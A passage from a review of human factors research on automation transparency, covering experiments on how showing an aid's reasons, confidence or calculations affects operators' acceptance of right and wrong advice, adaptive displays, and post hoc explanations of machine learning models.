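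According to Bhaskara, showing the reasons raised acceptance of correct advice by 11 points, to 87 percent, and rejection of wrong advice by 12 points, to 67 percent. Also showing uncertainty hardly changed acceptance of correct advice, which reached 89 percent, but it raised rejection of wrong advice to 81 percent. Participants took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload.

These results were almost everything advocates of transparency could have wanted, but they came from a small number of missions, and each person had only three chances per screen to catch a wrong recommendation.

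### More agreement, but no more errors caught

In the larger 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the high-transparency screen clearly helped participants accept correct recommendations, but not reject wrong ones. Participants accepted about 91 percent of correct recommendations with it and 86 percent without it. They rejected 73 percent of wrong recommendations with it and 72 percent without it, so with either screen they followed about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block. Sensitivity, the measure of how well they told correct advice from wrong, rose from 1.81 to 2.15, while c, the measure of response bias, fell from −0.25 to −0.39, which indicates a stronger tendency to accept advice.

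Participants also decided about a second faster, reported less workload and rated the Recommender higher for trust. Their overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Without the reasons, they had been roughly as accurate with the Recommender as in practice without it. This comparison is loose because the practice was only 20 missions at the start, but it suggests that advice without reasons may be of little help to someone who can do the task alone.

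In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) made the Recommender right on 65 percent of missions for some participants and 90 percent for others. They left out the least transparent display and compared a medium-transparency display, which showed the Recommender's final scores, with a high-transparency one, which also showed how it had calculated them.

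This experiment defined a hit more strictly. Participants had to accept the right plan and also state correctly whether the information behind it was accurate, since the Recommender sometimes made a mistake that did not affect its choice. With the medium screen, participants had fewer hits when the aid was unreliable, but with the high screen its reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that transparency had removed the extra disuse that comes with an unreliable aid.

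Under the strict definition, someone who accepted the right plan but misjudged the information behind it did not score a hit, even though they had used the advice properly. Part of the improvement may therefore have been in auditing the Recommender rather than in using its advice. The two groups also had different mixes of errors, but that does not explain the result, which held for the 90 missions that were identical for both groups.

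Transparency did not stop participants from accepting wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid, which was correct 90 percent of the time. They rejected 65 percent of its wrong recommendations with the high-transparency screen and 67 percent with the medium-transparency one. Participants using the less reliable aid rejected 76 percent with the high-transparency screen. The rates for the more reliable aid are rough because it could give each participant at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions.

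| Experiment | What the fuller screen added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons | 76% → 87% | 55% → 67% |
| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty, in addition to reasons | 87% → 89% | 67% → 81% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | The aid's scores and how it calculated them | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | How the aid calculated its scores | 88% → 94% (strict definition) | No significant change |

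Other experiments on the task have been less favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara, Duong and others in which people with the more transparent aid rejected wrong advice less often and had lower sensitivity. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that high transparency made decisions faster but not more accurate, although their pooled analysis of the laboratory's experiments still favoured it. They chose a sample size that gave them a 95 percent chance of detecting a small to medium effect, so too few participants is unlikely to explain the lack of a benefit. Unusually, low- and high-transparency missions came in random order, so participants could not settle into a routine with either screen.

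### Telling people how confident the aid is

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people catch more of an aid's mistakes when it warns them when to check its advice. About half of their participants saw a label with each recommendation that described the Recommender as either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Participants learned in training that these meant 90 and 60 percent. The labels were accurate. In each block, highly confident advice was right on 45 of 50 missions and somewhat confident advice on 30 of 50.

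The researchers hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to check the bar graphs at the right moments, so that the labels and the reasons would work better together. But the labels didn't improve overall accuracy, speed or workload with either screen. People did use them, rejecting 74 percent of wrong advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 64 percent when it was highly confident, but they also accepted less of the right advice when confidence was lower. The labels changed how willing people were to agree without helping them tell right advice from wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out over the whole experiment.

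Participants could have made better use of the labels. On the highly confident missions, they chose correctly about 88 percent of the time, but accepting every recommendation would have made them right on 90 percent. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) explains that people tend to do worse than a highly reliable aid would alone because they overrule it too often, and cites the term "ironic efficiency" for this pattern.

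Confidence information has helped in some other settings. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots deciding how to handle ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice when a graph showed the aid's current confidence. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it. Some pilots reported doing this, even though it meant rejecting some correct advice. Graded alarms have also outperformed on-off alarms in studies where people had another task to do at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may depend more on such cues when they have less time to check the advice themselves.

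In a simplified ship-navigation task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) also found no benefit from displaying confidence estimates beside an aid's recommendations for avoiding collisions (*Transparent systems, opaque results*). Participants followed the aid less on harder problems, where they might be expected to need it most. The aid was less reliable on those problems, so participants trusted it less.

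### Why agreement grows faster than error detection

One likely cause is that the Recommender's graph comes from the same calculation as its recommendation, so when the advice is wrong, the graph still supports it. In the thunderstorm example, the drone has the shorter bar, the green outline and the word "better" in the table. The only sign of trouble is a missing symbol, which is probably harder to notice than a misleading one. When the advice is right, the participant can confirm it at a glance without doing any sums. The screen therefore helps participants a lot in accepting right advice but only somewhat in rejecting wrong advice.

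People may also check less when they can see the reasons. According to theories of supervisory monitoring, people's attention to information depends on how useful they expect it to be relative to the effort of looking. If an aid has been right nine times out of ten, inspecting its graph hardly seems worth the effort. Gegoff and colleagues favour this explanation for the misuse in their 2023 experiment, where participants decided fastest when the aid was both reliable and highly transparent.

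*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence of reduced checking. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but paid a small financial penalty each time. Those with the more transparent aid used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. But when a wrong decision cost more money, people checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice.

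People may use a calculator less because the screen already shows the sums, not because they are taking less care. Loft and colleagues count the reduction as a benefit, since it saved time without making decisions worse. Faster decisions are also ambiguous, since people may find the graph easy to read or may have stopped reading it. Gegoff and colleagues propose tracking participants' eyes, or covering each piece of information until the participant chooses to uncover it. Either method would show whether people miss the error because they never look at the graph or because they look and do not understand it.

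Fuller reasons also do not seem to protect people who are busy or hurried. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants the same kind of task with less time. According to the literature review in the 2025 study by Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency did not offset the harm that time pressure did to people's use of the advice or, in another experiment, the harm from a second task.

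Greater trust is a less convincing explanation. Trust rose with transparency in the 2024 experiment, but in the 2023 experiment people had more hits with the high-transparency screen and did not trust the aid more. Pharmer and colleagues also found only a weak relation between how much people trusted their aid and how often they followed it.

### Reasons without a recommendation

Some researchers blame the recommendation itself. Someone who has already seen an answer may look at the evidence only long enough to find support for it, but would have to use the evidence to decide alone. On this view, designers should show the aid's analysis without its recommendation.

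Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this on 142 students. One group saw only the basic mission information, another saw the system's final scores, and a third also saw how it had calculated them. Each participant did 60 missions without a recommendation and 60 with one, and 82.5 percent of the recommendations were right. After each choice, the groups that saw the scores also had to judge whether the system's information was accurate.

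The students did examine the information slightly more closely when they had no recommendation, judging its accuracy correctly 94 percent of the time, against 93 percent with one. But they chose the right vehicle less often, on 85 percent of missions, against 89 percent with a recommendation. The extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it, and they then chose correctly on 91 percent of missions. Without a recommendation, it raised their workload and did not measurably improve their choices.

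This is fairly good evidence against removing recommendations from a task like this one. It is weaker evidence that reasons work only in combination with advice. The researchers found an improvement in one condition and none in the other, but no statistically significant difference between the two. The students also received immediate feedback after every mission, which taught them how far to rely on the system. An operator in the field might wait a long time to find out whether the advice was right, or never find out.

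The experiment also suggests that the form of an explanation matters, as well as the amount. Participants who saw how the system had calculated its scores decided about four seconds faster than those who saw only the scores, and reported less workload, even though they had more on the screen. When the calculation is shown, a person can check a score by comparing symbols on the graph with symbols on the map instead of recalculating it. Gegoff and colleagues attribute these benefits to their simple graphics, and note that other studies used text or complicated diagrams.

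### How much agreement is too much?

The 2024 findings look alarming if any movement towards agreement counts as a fault. But an aid that is right three times out of four deserves a good deal of agreement. Signal detection theory gives the bias that would serve a person best:

best c = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d'

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, and k is the harm from accepting wrong advice divided by the harm from rejecting right advice. If both mistakes are equally harmful, k is 1. With p at 0.75 and d' at about 2, the best c is about −0.55. The reasons moved participants in the 2024 experiment from −0.25 to −0.39, which is closer to that value, but they still agreed less than they should have if they only wanted as many correct choices as possible.

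The answer depends heavily on k. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad as rejecting right advice, the best c is 0, and the participants agreed too often from the start. In a laboratory, choosing the wrong vehicle costs a student a little money. At sea or in combat, accepting wrong advice might kill people, while rejecting right advice might waste some fuel. A screen that encourages agreement without exposing errors would be a poor choice there. Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice, though it did not lead people to accept more incorrect advice in their own experiment.

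The higher stakes in the experiment by Loft and colleagues made people more cautious in this way. People can therefore adjust their caution to how serious a mistake would be, at least when they know this in advance. But people who become more cautious without getting better at spotting errors also reject more correct advice, so a designer who wants them to accept less wrong advice and reject less correct advice has to improve the evidence they see.

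### Which errors can reasons expose?

In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, unlike in most later ones, reasons helped people reject wrong advice. The kind of mistake the agent made may explain this. It went wrong because it lacked outside information, such as a change in what the commander wanted, and the reasons it displayed were always accurate. A participant who had just read the commander's message could see from the agent's list of factors that it had not considered the message, and did not have to find an error in the reasons themselves. The agent was also wrong on three missions in eight, which made checking worthwhile.

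Bhaskara describes a similar benefit in a 2016 study by Wright and colleagues, in which participants guided a convoy through a city while an agent suggested changes of route. When the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer of its wrong suggestions. When it also gave the age of the fog report, the benefit disappeared. An old report might mean that the fog had cleared, but the message included no guidance on how much weight to give the report's age. Wright and colleagues thought the added information had made the advice ambiguous.

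Some errors don't show in the reasons an aid displays. Short's master's thesis compares two kinds of error in an easily understood task. Participants decided whether to close a school because of snow, which they were supposed to do if more than six inches fell. They saw a forecast, with or without the raw data behind it, that was right either 70 or 90 percent of the time.

In the first experiment, with 208 people, the forecast was wrong only because weather is hard to predict. The raw data agreed with the forecast, so participants could not use them to detect a mistake. In the second, with 163 people, the algorithm miscalculated, so the raw data could contradict its forecast. Short found that greater reliability increased trust, dependence on the forecast and accuracy. Showing the data had less definite effects, with a trend toward helping most when the forecast was less reliable. That trend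 fits the finding by Gegoff and colleagues that transparency reduced disuse of an unreliable aid.

An aid's reasons are most useful for catching errors when the operator has independent information to compare them with, such as the map in the vehicle task or a commander's message. On the 737 MAX, a display of MCAS's reasons might have indicated that the nose was too high, and only the other sensor's reading would have shown the pilots that this was false.

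Operators can also learn beforehand which information an aid uses. In their other experiment, Pharmer and colleagues explained this in the instructions and added nothing to the screen during the task. Participants followed the aid more often and performed better. Lyons had argued that training could provide transparency, and this result is some evidence for his view. Such instructions are also easy to provide and take no attention away from the task. But instructions given beforehand can describe only how an aid normally works. A navigator would learn from them that a collision-avoidance system uses radar, but not that the radar has just missed a small boat.

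## How much to show, and when

Designers often automate a task because the operator has too much to do. But reading about what the automation is doing also takes effort, which offsets some of the work saved. In *Delegation and transparency*, Christopher Miller (2014) argued that transparency makes no sense if it means people should know everything the automation does and why, because the automation would then save them no mental work.

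The conflict is worst when the operator is busiest, which is often when the information matters most. Sometimes the information cannot reach the operator at all, for example when an enemy jams a drone's radio link.

Much of the evidence so far suggests that showing more does not add to people's workload. The navigators who tested the layered ship display reported no extra workload with the fullest version, and students choosing between vehicles often reported less workload when they could see the aid's reasons. Miller objects that researchers have rarely measured workload when people were overloaded, and that they have relied on coarse questionnaires. The objection has some force, because reading the display was the navigators' main job in the experiment, so it could hardly distract them from other work.

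### Before and after the mission

Miller proposes moving much of the disclosure to quieter times, which he calls "displaced transparency". A supervisor and a machine can go over the machine's goals, methods and priorities in planning or training, and review its decisions in a debriefing. The machine then has much less to report during the mission.

He illustrates this with a reconnaissance flight. The agreed plan is for an aircraft to spend an hour flying to an area and an hour searching it. If it has found a target by then, it will stay and watch for another hour. Otherwise, it will fly to an exit point. Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor can work out, without any message, that the aircraft is still on its way, why it is going there and what it will do next. Those are the three levels of the SAT model. If the aircraft later sent the single word "monitoring", the supervisor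 would also know that it had found a target.

Knowing the plan helps the supervisor even when the aircraft can't complete it. If the aircraft reports a fuel leak, the supervisor already knows roughly where the aircraft is and how far it has to fly home, and can see that it will have to stop watching the target.

To account for this, Miller draws on the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues, who treat explanation as a way of reconciling two people's mental models. People ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and seldom when they would have made the same decision themselves, so a team that has planned together needs fewer explanations during the work. A debriefing comes too late to correct a decision, but it can prepare the supervisor for the next mission. For example, a supervisor who learns that a teammate tends to hurry can predict what that teammate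 will do with an ambiguous sighting.

The best evidence for this comes from studies of people working together. Miller cites a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 participants, in which debriefings improved performance by about 25 percent on average. He had not tested his predictions about machines when he proposed them. The experiment by Pharmer and colleagues described earlier gives those predictions some support, since people used a collision-avoidance aid better after reading what information it used.

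Research on automated driving also offers some support. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) reports that drivers' trust fell temporarily after malfunctions and takeover requests, then recovered as the car drove without errors. Telling drivers about the system beforehand prevented the drop. This is a good result if the drivers had expected such failures and already allowed for them. But steady trust is not a benefit in itself, since a driver whose car has just malfunctioned may be right to trust it less.

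Barber and co-authors have since written guidelines for transparency before, during and after a task, using defence against small drones as their example. The "during" part is hard to drop because the supervisor knows from the plan only what should be happening, and silence could mean that all is well or that the link has failed. Reporting only departures from the plan would take much less of the supervisor's attention, but the machine has to recognise a departure first. The autopilot of the China Airlines 747 was keeping the wings level as normal, and nothing in it identified 20 degrees of wheel as a departure to report.

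### How much reasoning to show

The simplest way to limit information during a mission is to show everyone the same fixed amount. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on how much of an agent's reasoning that amount should include. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles and watched the vehicles' camera feeds for threats, while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong.

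Wright and colleagues showed each participant one of three amounts of reasoning to find out which best prevented complacency. They measured complacency largely by how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

In the first experiment, the map showed events on the convoy's current route but not on the suggested alternative. This appears to be the convoy study described earlier, in which giving people a reason made them less complacent, but also telling them the age of the fog report made them complacent again. When participants had both pieces of information, they also performed worse and calibrated their trust less well.

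In the second experiment, the map showed events on both routes, and the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Wright and colleagues suggest that when people have more information about their surroundings, individual differences may matter more than access to the agent's reasoning. The traits they tested included spatial ability, working memory and general tendency towards complacency. They also conclude that giving operators more information of their own may offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation.

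This fits the vehicle experiments, where reasons exposed an error only if people had something independent to compare them with. Participants who can see what lies on both routes need the agent's account less than those who can see only the current route, who depend on it and can't easily judge whether an old fog report still matters. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, though, because they used different participants.

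The results do not show a general limit beyond which more reasoning makes people complacent. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the fullest display also covered the quality of the agent's information, and people rejected more wrong advice with it. That display showed participants what the agent was unsure of, whereas people shown the age of a fog report had to decide for themselves how unsure to be. A designer should probably worry less about how many items are on the screen than about whether the operator can tell what each one implies for the decision.

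### Letting the operator ask

Operators and the decisions they face vary, so a designer might let operators ask for more information when they want it. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared this with a display that made people step through all the information in a fixed order. Those who could choose asked for the fuller information on 68 percent of missions. They decided faster and reported more trust than those who had to step through everything, and were about as accurate.

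In their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether choice could also improve accuracy. They reasoned that someone who chooses to open a fuller screen expects it to be useful, and so may read it more carefully than someone who gets it automatically. Both experiments used the laboratory's task of choosing between two vehicles, with an aid that was right on 80 percent of missions. Participants did 50 missions with the plain screen, 50 with the fuller one and 50 in which they could choose. The researchers designed the fuller screen to appear without delay or clutter, to avoid discouraging people from using it.

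In the first experiment, 73 students looked over each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose either the plain screen or the fuller one. They chose the fuller one 39 percent of the time. In the second, 88 students started each mission with the plain screen and could click a button at any point to see more. They did so on 43 percent of missions.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
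| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the fuller screen | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Participants who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Better at telling right advice from wrong when free to choose | No | No |

People were no more accurate when they could choose than when they used either fixed screen. Having the choice led them to accept more right advice than they did with the plain screen, but not to catch more wrong advice. In the first experiment, they also reported more workload when they could choose, perhaps because choosing was an extra task. The second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, did not find that difference.

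In the first experiment, the students tended to choose the fuller screen for missions they had rated as harder. Those missions averaged 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, and the others 3.9. But the students chose it about as often when a mistake would cost them more money (40 percent) as when it would cost them less (37 percent). An operator who asks for help only when a problem looks hard will miss errors in problems that look easy, and higher stakes don't seem to prevent this.

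Part of the trouble may be that people can see when a mission is difficult but not when the advice is wrong. When the aid overlooked a storm, the clearest sign was a missing symbol on the fuller screen, which confident participants had no reason to open. Tatasciore and colleagues similarly suggest that people may misjudge their own need for help, and propose showing a difficulty rating for each mission. The rating might lead people to open the fuller screen more often on hard missions, but it would not help on an easy mission where the aid had made a mistake.

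The paper does not conclude that people chose the fuller screen too rarely. People chose it for harder missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without it would be unfair. Even when everyone had to use it, the fuller screen gave no significant overall gain in accuracy in these two experiments, so there was little benefit for choice to increase. The students were also still improving at the end of the sessions, and an experienced operator might know better when to look at the fuller screen.

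### Letting the system adjust

The system may be able to detect when operators need more information, even if they cannot. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues built a controller that estimates a person's trust and workload and adjusts the display to suit.

They tested it on an online game in which participants searched 15 buildings per mission, some with gunmen inside. Before entering each building, the participant chose light or heavy armour. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy. A participant who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to an injury. A robot surveyed the building first and recommended which armour to wear, and it was right 70 percent of the time. The low-transparency display showed only the robot's finding and recommendation. The medium one added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had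 detected, and the high one also added seven thermal images, which participants could inspect.

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

| Part of the model | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
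| Observations | Whether the person agrees with the robot, and how long they take to respond |
| Inputs | The robot's recommendation, whether its last one was right, and the display |
| What the controller can choose | The display: low, medium or high transparency |
| Reward | A penalty for time lost through the choice of armour, and a penalty for time spent deciding |

Akash and colleagues first estimated the model's probabilities from 196 people who used each display for a whole mission. Agreement then serves as evidence of high trust, and a slow response as evidence of high workload. After each building, the controller updates its estimate of the person's state using Bayes' rule, and picks the display with the highest expected reward over the current and later buildings. The reward is a weighted sum:

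R = ζ × R(decision) + (1 − ζ) × R(time)

Both parts are negative numbers of seconds, and ζ (zeta) sets how much good decisions matter relative to quick ones. When ζ is 0.50, a second lost to the wrong armour counts the same as a second spent thinking. At 0.91 it counts about ten times as much, and at 0.95 nineteen times as much.

With ζ at 0.50, the controller never showed the thermal images. The time penalties help explain why. Gunmen were present half the time, so someone who always wore heavy armour would take 7 seconds per building, while someone who always knew the truth would average 5. The images could save such a cautious player at most 2 seconds. In the fitted model, people under high workload took about 2.3 seconds longer to respond than people under low workload, which was enough to cancel that saving. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, the controller did show the images, mainly when it estimated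 that trust was very high and the person might follow a mistaken recommendation from the robot.

Akash and colleagues then tried these three settings on about 200 new participants. People made the best decisions with the fixed high-transparency display, but they also responded most slowly. The adaptive versions fell between the fixed low and fixed high displays on both measures, and came closer to the high one as ζ rose. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with the fixed medium display, but took longer.

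The controller therefore let designers trade accuracy against speed, which is useful. But designers can already do this more coarsely by picking one of the three fixed displays. To justify its complexity, an adaptive display would have to produce better decisions than a fixed one in the same time, or equally good decisions faster, and the comparison with the medium display does not show that.

Trust, as defined in the model, is also very close to agreement. In the fitted model, a person with high trust agrees with the robot 98 percent of the time, and one with low trust disagrees more than 99 percent of the time. Lee and See had good reason to separate trust from reliance. A participant who sees a gunman in a thermal image and overrules the robot has used the display as intended, but the controller would treat this as a sign of low trust.

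When a display changes by itself, an operator may not know whether an image is missing because the robot has none or because the controller withheld it. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, and they acknowledge that the model does not account for the effect of rapid changes.

### Twenty-four Army aviators

Miller's worry concerns people with several things to do at once. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army experiment with such people. The 24 participants were qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In a simple desktop simulation, they responded to warning lights, set radios to the frequencies they heard, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks, at the same time.

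The automation could take over any of these tasks and did them about as well as a novice would. The software estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks active at that moment. When the estimate rose above a threshold, the automation either offered to take a task or took it, and when the estimate fell low enough, it either offered the task back or returned it. Every pilot flew four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two ways of handing over control. The "opaque" display had only a set of switches for the automation. The "transparent" display added a panel that showed the current workload estimate and the thresholds, and let the pilot adjust to some extent how the automation made its decisions. In voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the pilot decided whether to make it, while in forced handovers the automation made the change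 without the pilot's consent.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised pilots' workload and harmed their multitasking, while the opaque display gave them better understanding and anticipation. For demanding flights, they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers by default, and more information on request. But several of their own averages suggest the opposite of what they conclude.

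| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

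Self-rated workload hardly differed between the displays. Multitasking and responses to the warning lights were better with the transparent display, and anticipation was much better. Only understanding was better with the opaque one. The original table lists the performance scores as negative numbers so that a higher value always means more workload, which makes them easy to misread. The researchers also combined their measures into statistical components before testing them together. The sign of such a component is arbitrary, which may explain why a real difference between the displays was described in the wrong direction.

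Some of the evidence does support Miller's worry. Pilots with the extra panel looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often, so the panel may have drawn attention away from them, as the separate agent displays at Halden may have done. But scores on those two tasks did not differ significantly between displays. The awareness scores are also hard to interpret. One anticipation question was how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload, which a pilot doesn't need to foresee.

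The case for voluntary handovers is stronger. With them, pilots understood the situation better on both displays and did much better at the radio task. But one question used to test understanding was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and pilots who had worked the switches themselves would naturally remember. Pilots also spent less time watching the automated fuel task if they had agreed to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues count this as a sign of trust, but because the automation performed like a novice, it could equally be complacency. The pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

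### Matching the method to the task

For a planned mission with quiet periods before and after it, Miller's approach is a sensible way to convey what does not change, such as the automation's purpose, methods and known weaknesses. It takes none of the operator's attention at the busiest moment, but the live display has to cover anything that was not in the plan.

When an operator has half a minute to judge a single recommendation, the results support showing the reasons every time. In the Australian laboratory's pooled results, doing so helped people accept correct advice and decide faster. Neither letting operators choose whether to see the reasons nor presenting information in a fixed sequence has improved on this. The two experiments on choice did not test the opposite default, in which the fuller screen stays up until the operator hides it. That default would let operators simplify the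 screen without relying on them to suspect a hidden error.

If seconds matter more than the occasional mistake, a brief fixed display is probably enough. The armour game suggests that detailed evidence can take more time to read than it saves, though the balance would change quickly if a mistake killed someone instead of wasting 20 seconds. An adaptive controller might do better than any fixed display in work where the stakes vary from one decision to the next, but nobody has shown this yet.

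The results conflict most for operators who have several tasks at once. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving them information on request, but the students who could request it did so on fewer than half of their missions and caught no more errors. A pilot managing four tasks has even less time to decide whether to open another display, but the Army's figures give little reason to hide it. Letting the pilot decide when to hand over a task has better support than either showing or hiding the display.

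## Learned systems whose workings cannot be read directly

Designers can decide how much of a system's reasoning to show only if they know what that reasoning is. In the Australian vehicle experiments, the aid followed a rule that the researchers had written, so they could draw its calculation as a few bars. Engineers build a machine learning system by giving it examples instead of writing such a rule. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples. The engineers can print out all of these numbers, but that would not help an operator, because the numbers do not correspond to anything an operator would call a reason.

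Even a fairly old-fashioned model can be too big to display. A decision tree is a chain of simple tests, such as whether a pressure is above some threshold, and most people can follow one on a page. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees. *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) started with a random forest that estimated the condition of hydraulic parts from 68 features of sensor data. The forest had thousands of trees, more than a maintenance engineer could read before deciding whether to replace a valve.

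### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Machine learning researchers use "transparent" inconsistently, according to Skraaning and colleagues. Some mean roughly what human factors researchers mean. Others reserve the word for a model that people can interpret because of how its developers built it, such as a single short decision tree. In this sense, a large random forest or a neural network is opaque whatever the display shows. Developers have to explain its outputs post hoc, by applying a separate method after the model has produced them.

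In the narrower sense, transparency is a property of the model, whereas seeing-into transparency depends on what the operator is shown. A short decision tree would be transparent to a machine learning researcher but invisible to the crew if the control panel didn't show it. An opaque model with a good explanation on the screen would be transparent to the crew but not to the researcher.

One post hoc method builds a simpler model that imitates the original. Others estimate how much each input influenced an output, or draw a picture of the model. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) compares three popular types of explanation. If a system warns that a pump is failing, a feature attribution might show that vibration influenced the warning most. A counterfactual explanation would give the smallest change that would have prevented the warning,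 such as 10 percent less vibration. An example-based explanation would show earlier pumps with similar readings.

A designer could avoid post hoc explanations by using only readable models. Skraaning and colleagues consider this a real option for nuclear plants, but they worry that it would mean giving up capability, because the most capable algorithms have so far tended to be the hardest to understand. This is only a tendency, though, and if a short decision tree predicts pump failures as well as a forest of many trees, the designer has little reason to use the forest.

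### Convincing explanations that do not match the model

A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model and still make sense to the person reading it. Suppose a model predicts pump failures from pressure alone. In the plant's records, pressure and temperature nearly always rise together, so a simpler model built to imitate the first one could use temperature and make almost the same predictions. An engineer who relied on the simpler model to explain a warning would attribute it to high temperature, find that the pump was indeed hot, and probably accept the explanation. If a faulty pressure sensor later caused false warnings, the engineer would keep checking the thermometer instead of the pressure sensor.

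The engineer could not detect the mistake from the screen, because the engineer can compare the explanation with the pump but not with the model's calculation. People may also overestimate what they have learned from an explanation. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Adhikari and others in which participants who received any information about a model's reasoning performed worse than those who received none, but reported understanding the system better.

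An explanation may match the model and still be of little use to an operator. Skraaning and colleagues point out that researchers originally intended both readable models and post hoc methods for AI developers, although later work, including a large US defence research programme, aimed at end users. A developer wants to know whether the model relies on sensible inputs across thousands of cases, and can retrain it if it doesn't. An operator must judge one warning, perhaps within a minute, and cannot change the model. A developer might notice a problem from a chart showing that vibration had a weight of 0.4, but an operator couldn't use the chart without knowing what weight vibration should have.

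Researchers call an explanation of the whole model global and an explanation of a single output local. Local explanations seem better suited to operators, and Rajabiyazdi and colleagues expected them to help people judge whether a particular output was correct.

### A maintenance aid that showed its reasons

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues tested this with 24 chemical engineering students. In each of 48 trials, an aid estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. The students then gave their own estimate. The aid was right in 40 of the 48 trials, or 83.3 percent.

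The experiment used four displays, and every student did 12 trials with each. The first had a diagram of the hydraulic system, graphs of the sensor readings and a table of thresholds and probabilities. The second added a bar graph of how much weight the aid had given to each of five features. The third instead added "if-then" rules showing which readings had crossed which thresholds, and the fourth added both.

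The students had learned a company procedure that listed five features for each part and specified when to give a noisy sensor the least weight. In half of the trials where the aid was wrong, it used a feature not on the list, and in the other half it used the wrong weights. A student with the bar graph could in principle spot either error by reading the bars.

The displays made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured, including students' trust, workload, confidence and speed, and how often they estimated the condition correctly, accepted right estimates and rejected wrong ones. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues reported finding no evidence for the common belief that presenting a rationale improves reliance and performance.

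The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The odds of a correct estimate were about 1.5 times as high with the bar graph as with the basic display, and the odds of accepting a right estimate were about 1.6 times as high. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The if-then rules showed no such tendency. Each student saw only two wrong estimates per display, or 48 across the group, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement in catching errors.

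The students may also have had little need for the explanations. They had been trained to work out the answer from the graphs and table on every display, so anyone who did the sums properly could ignore the aid. To make the task manageable, the researchers had replaced the 68 features with five for each part and calculated the weights themselves from engineering principles. The explanations matched this simplified aid, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the lack of benefit. But the simplified aid was also much easier to explain than the forest it came from, and the researchers suggest that complex models may not lend themselves to controlled experiments at all.

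### Haag's meta-analysis

Pooling studies can reveal effects too small for a single experiment to detect. Haag combined 16 studies from 14 papers and measured the share of yes-or-no decisions that people got right. The results are standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

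| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.48 means the average person with explained advice did better than about 68 percent of people with no help. A difference of 0.09 means the same person did better than only about 54 percent of people given advice without an explanation. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice itself, and Haag could not detect a separate effect of the explanations.

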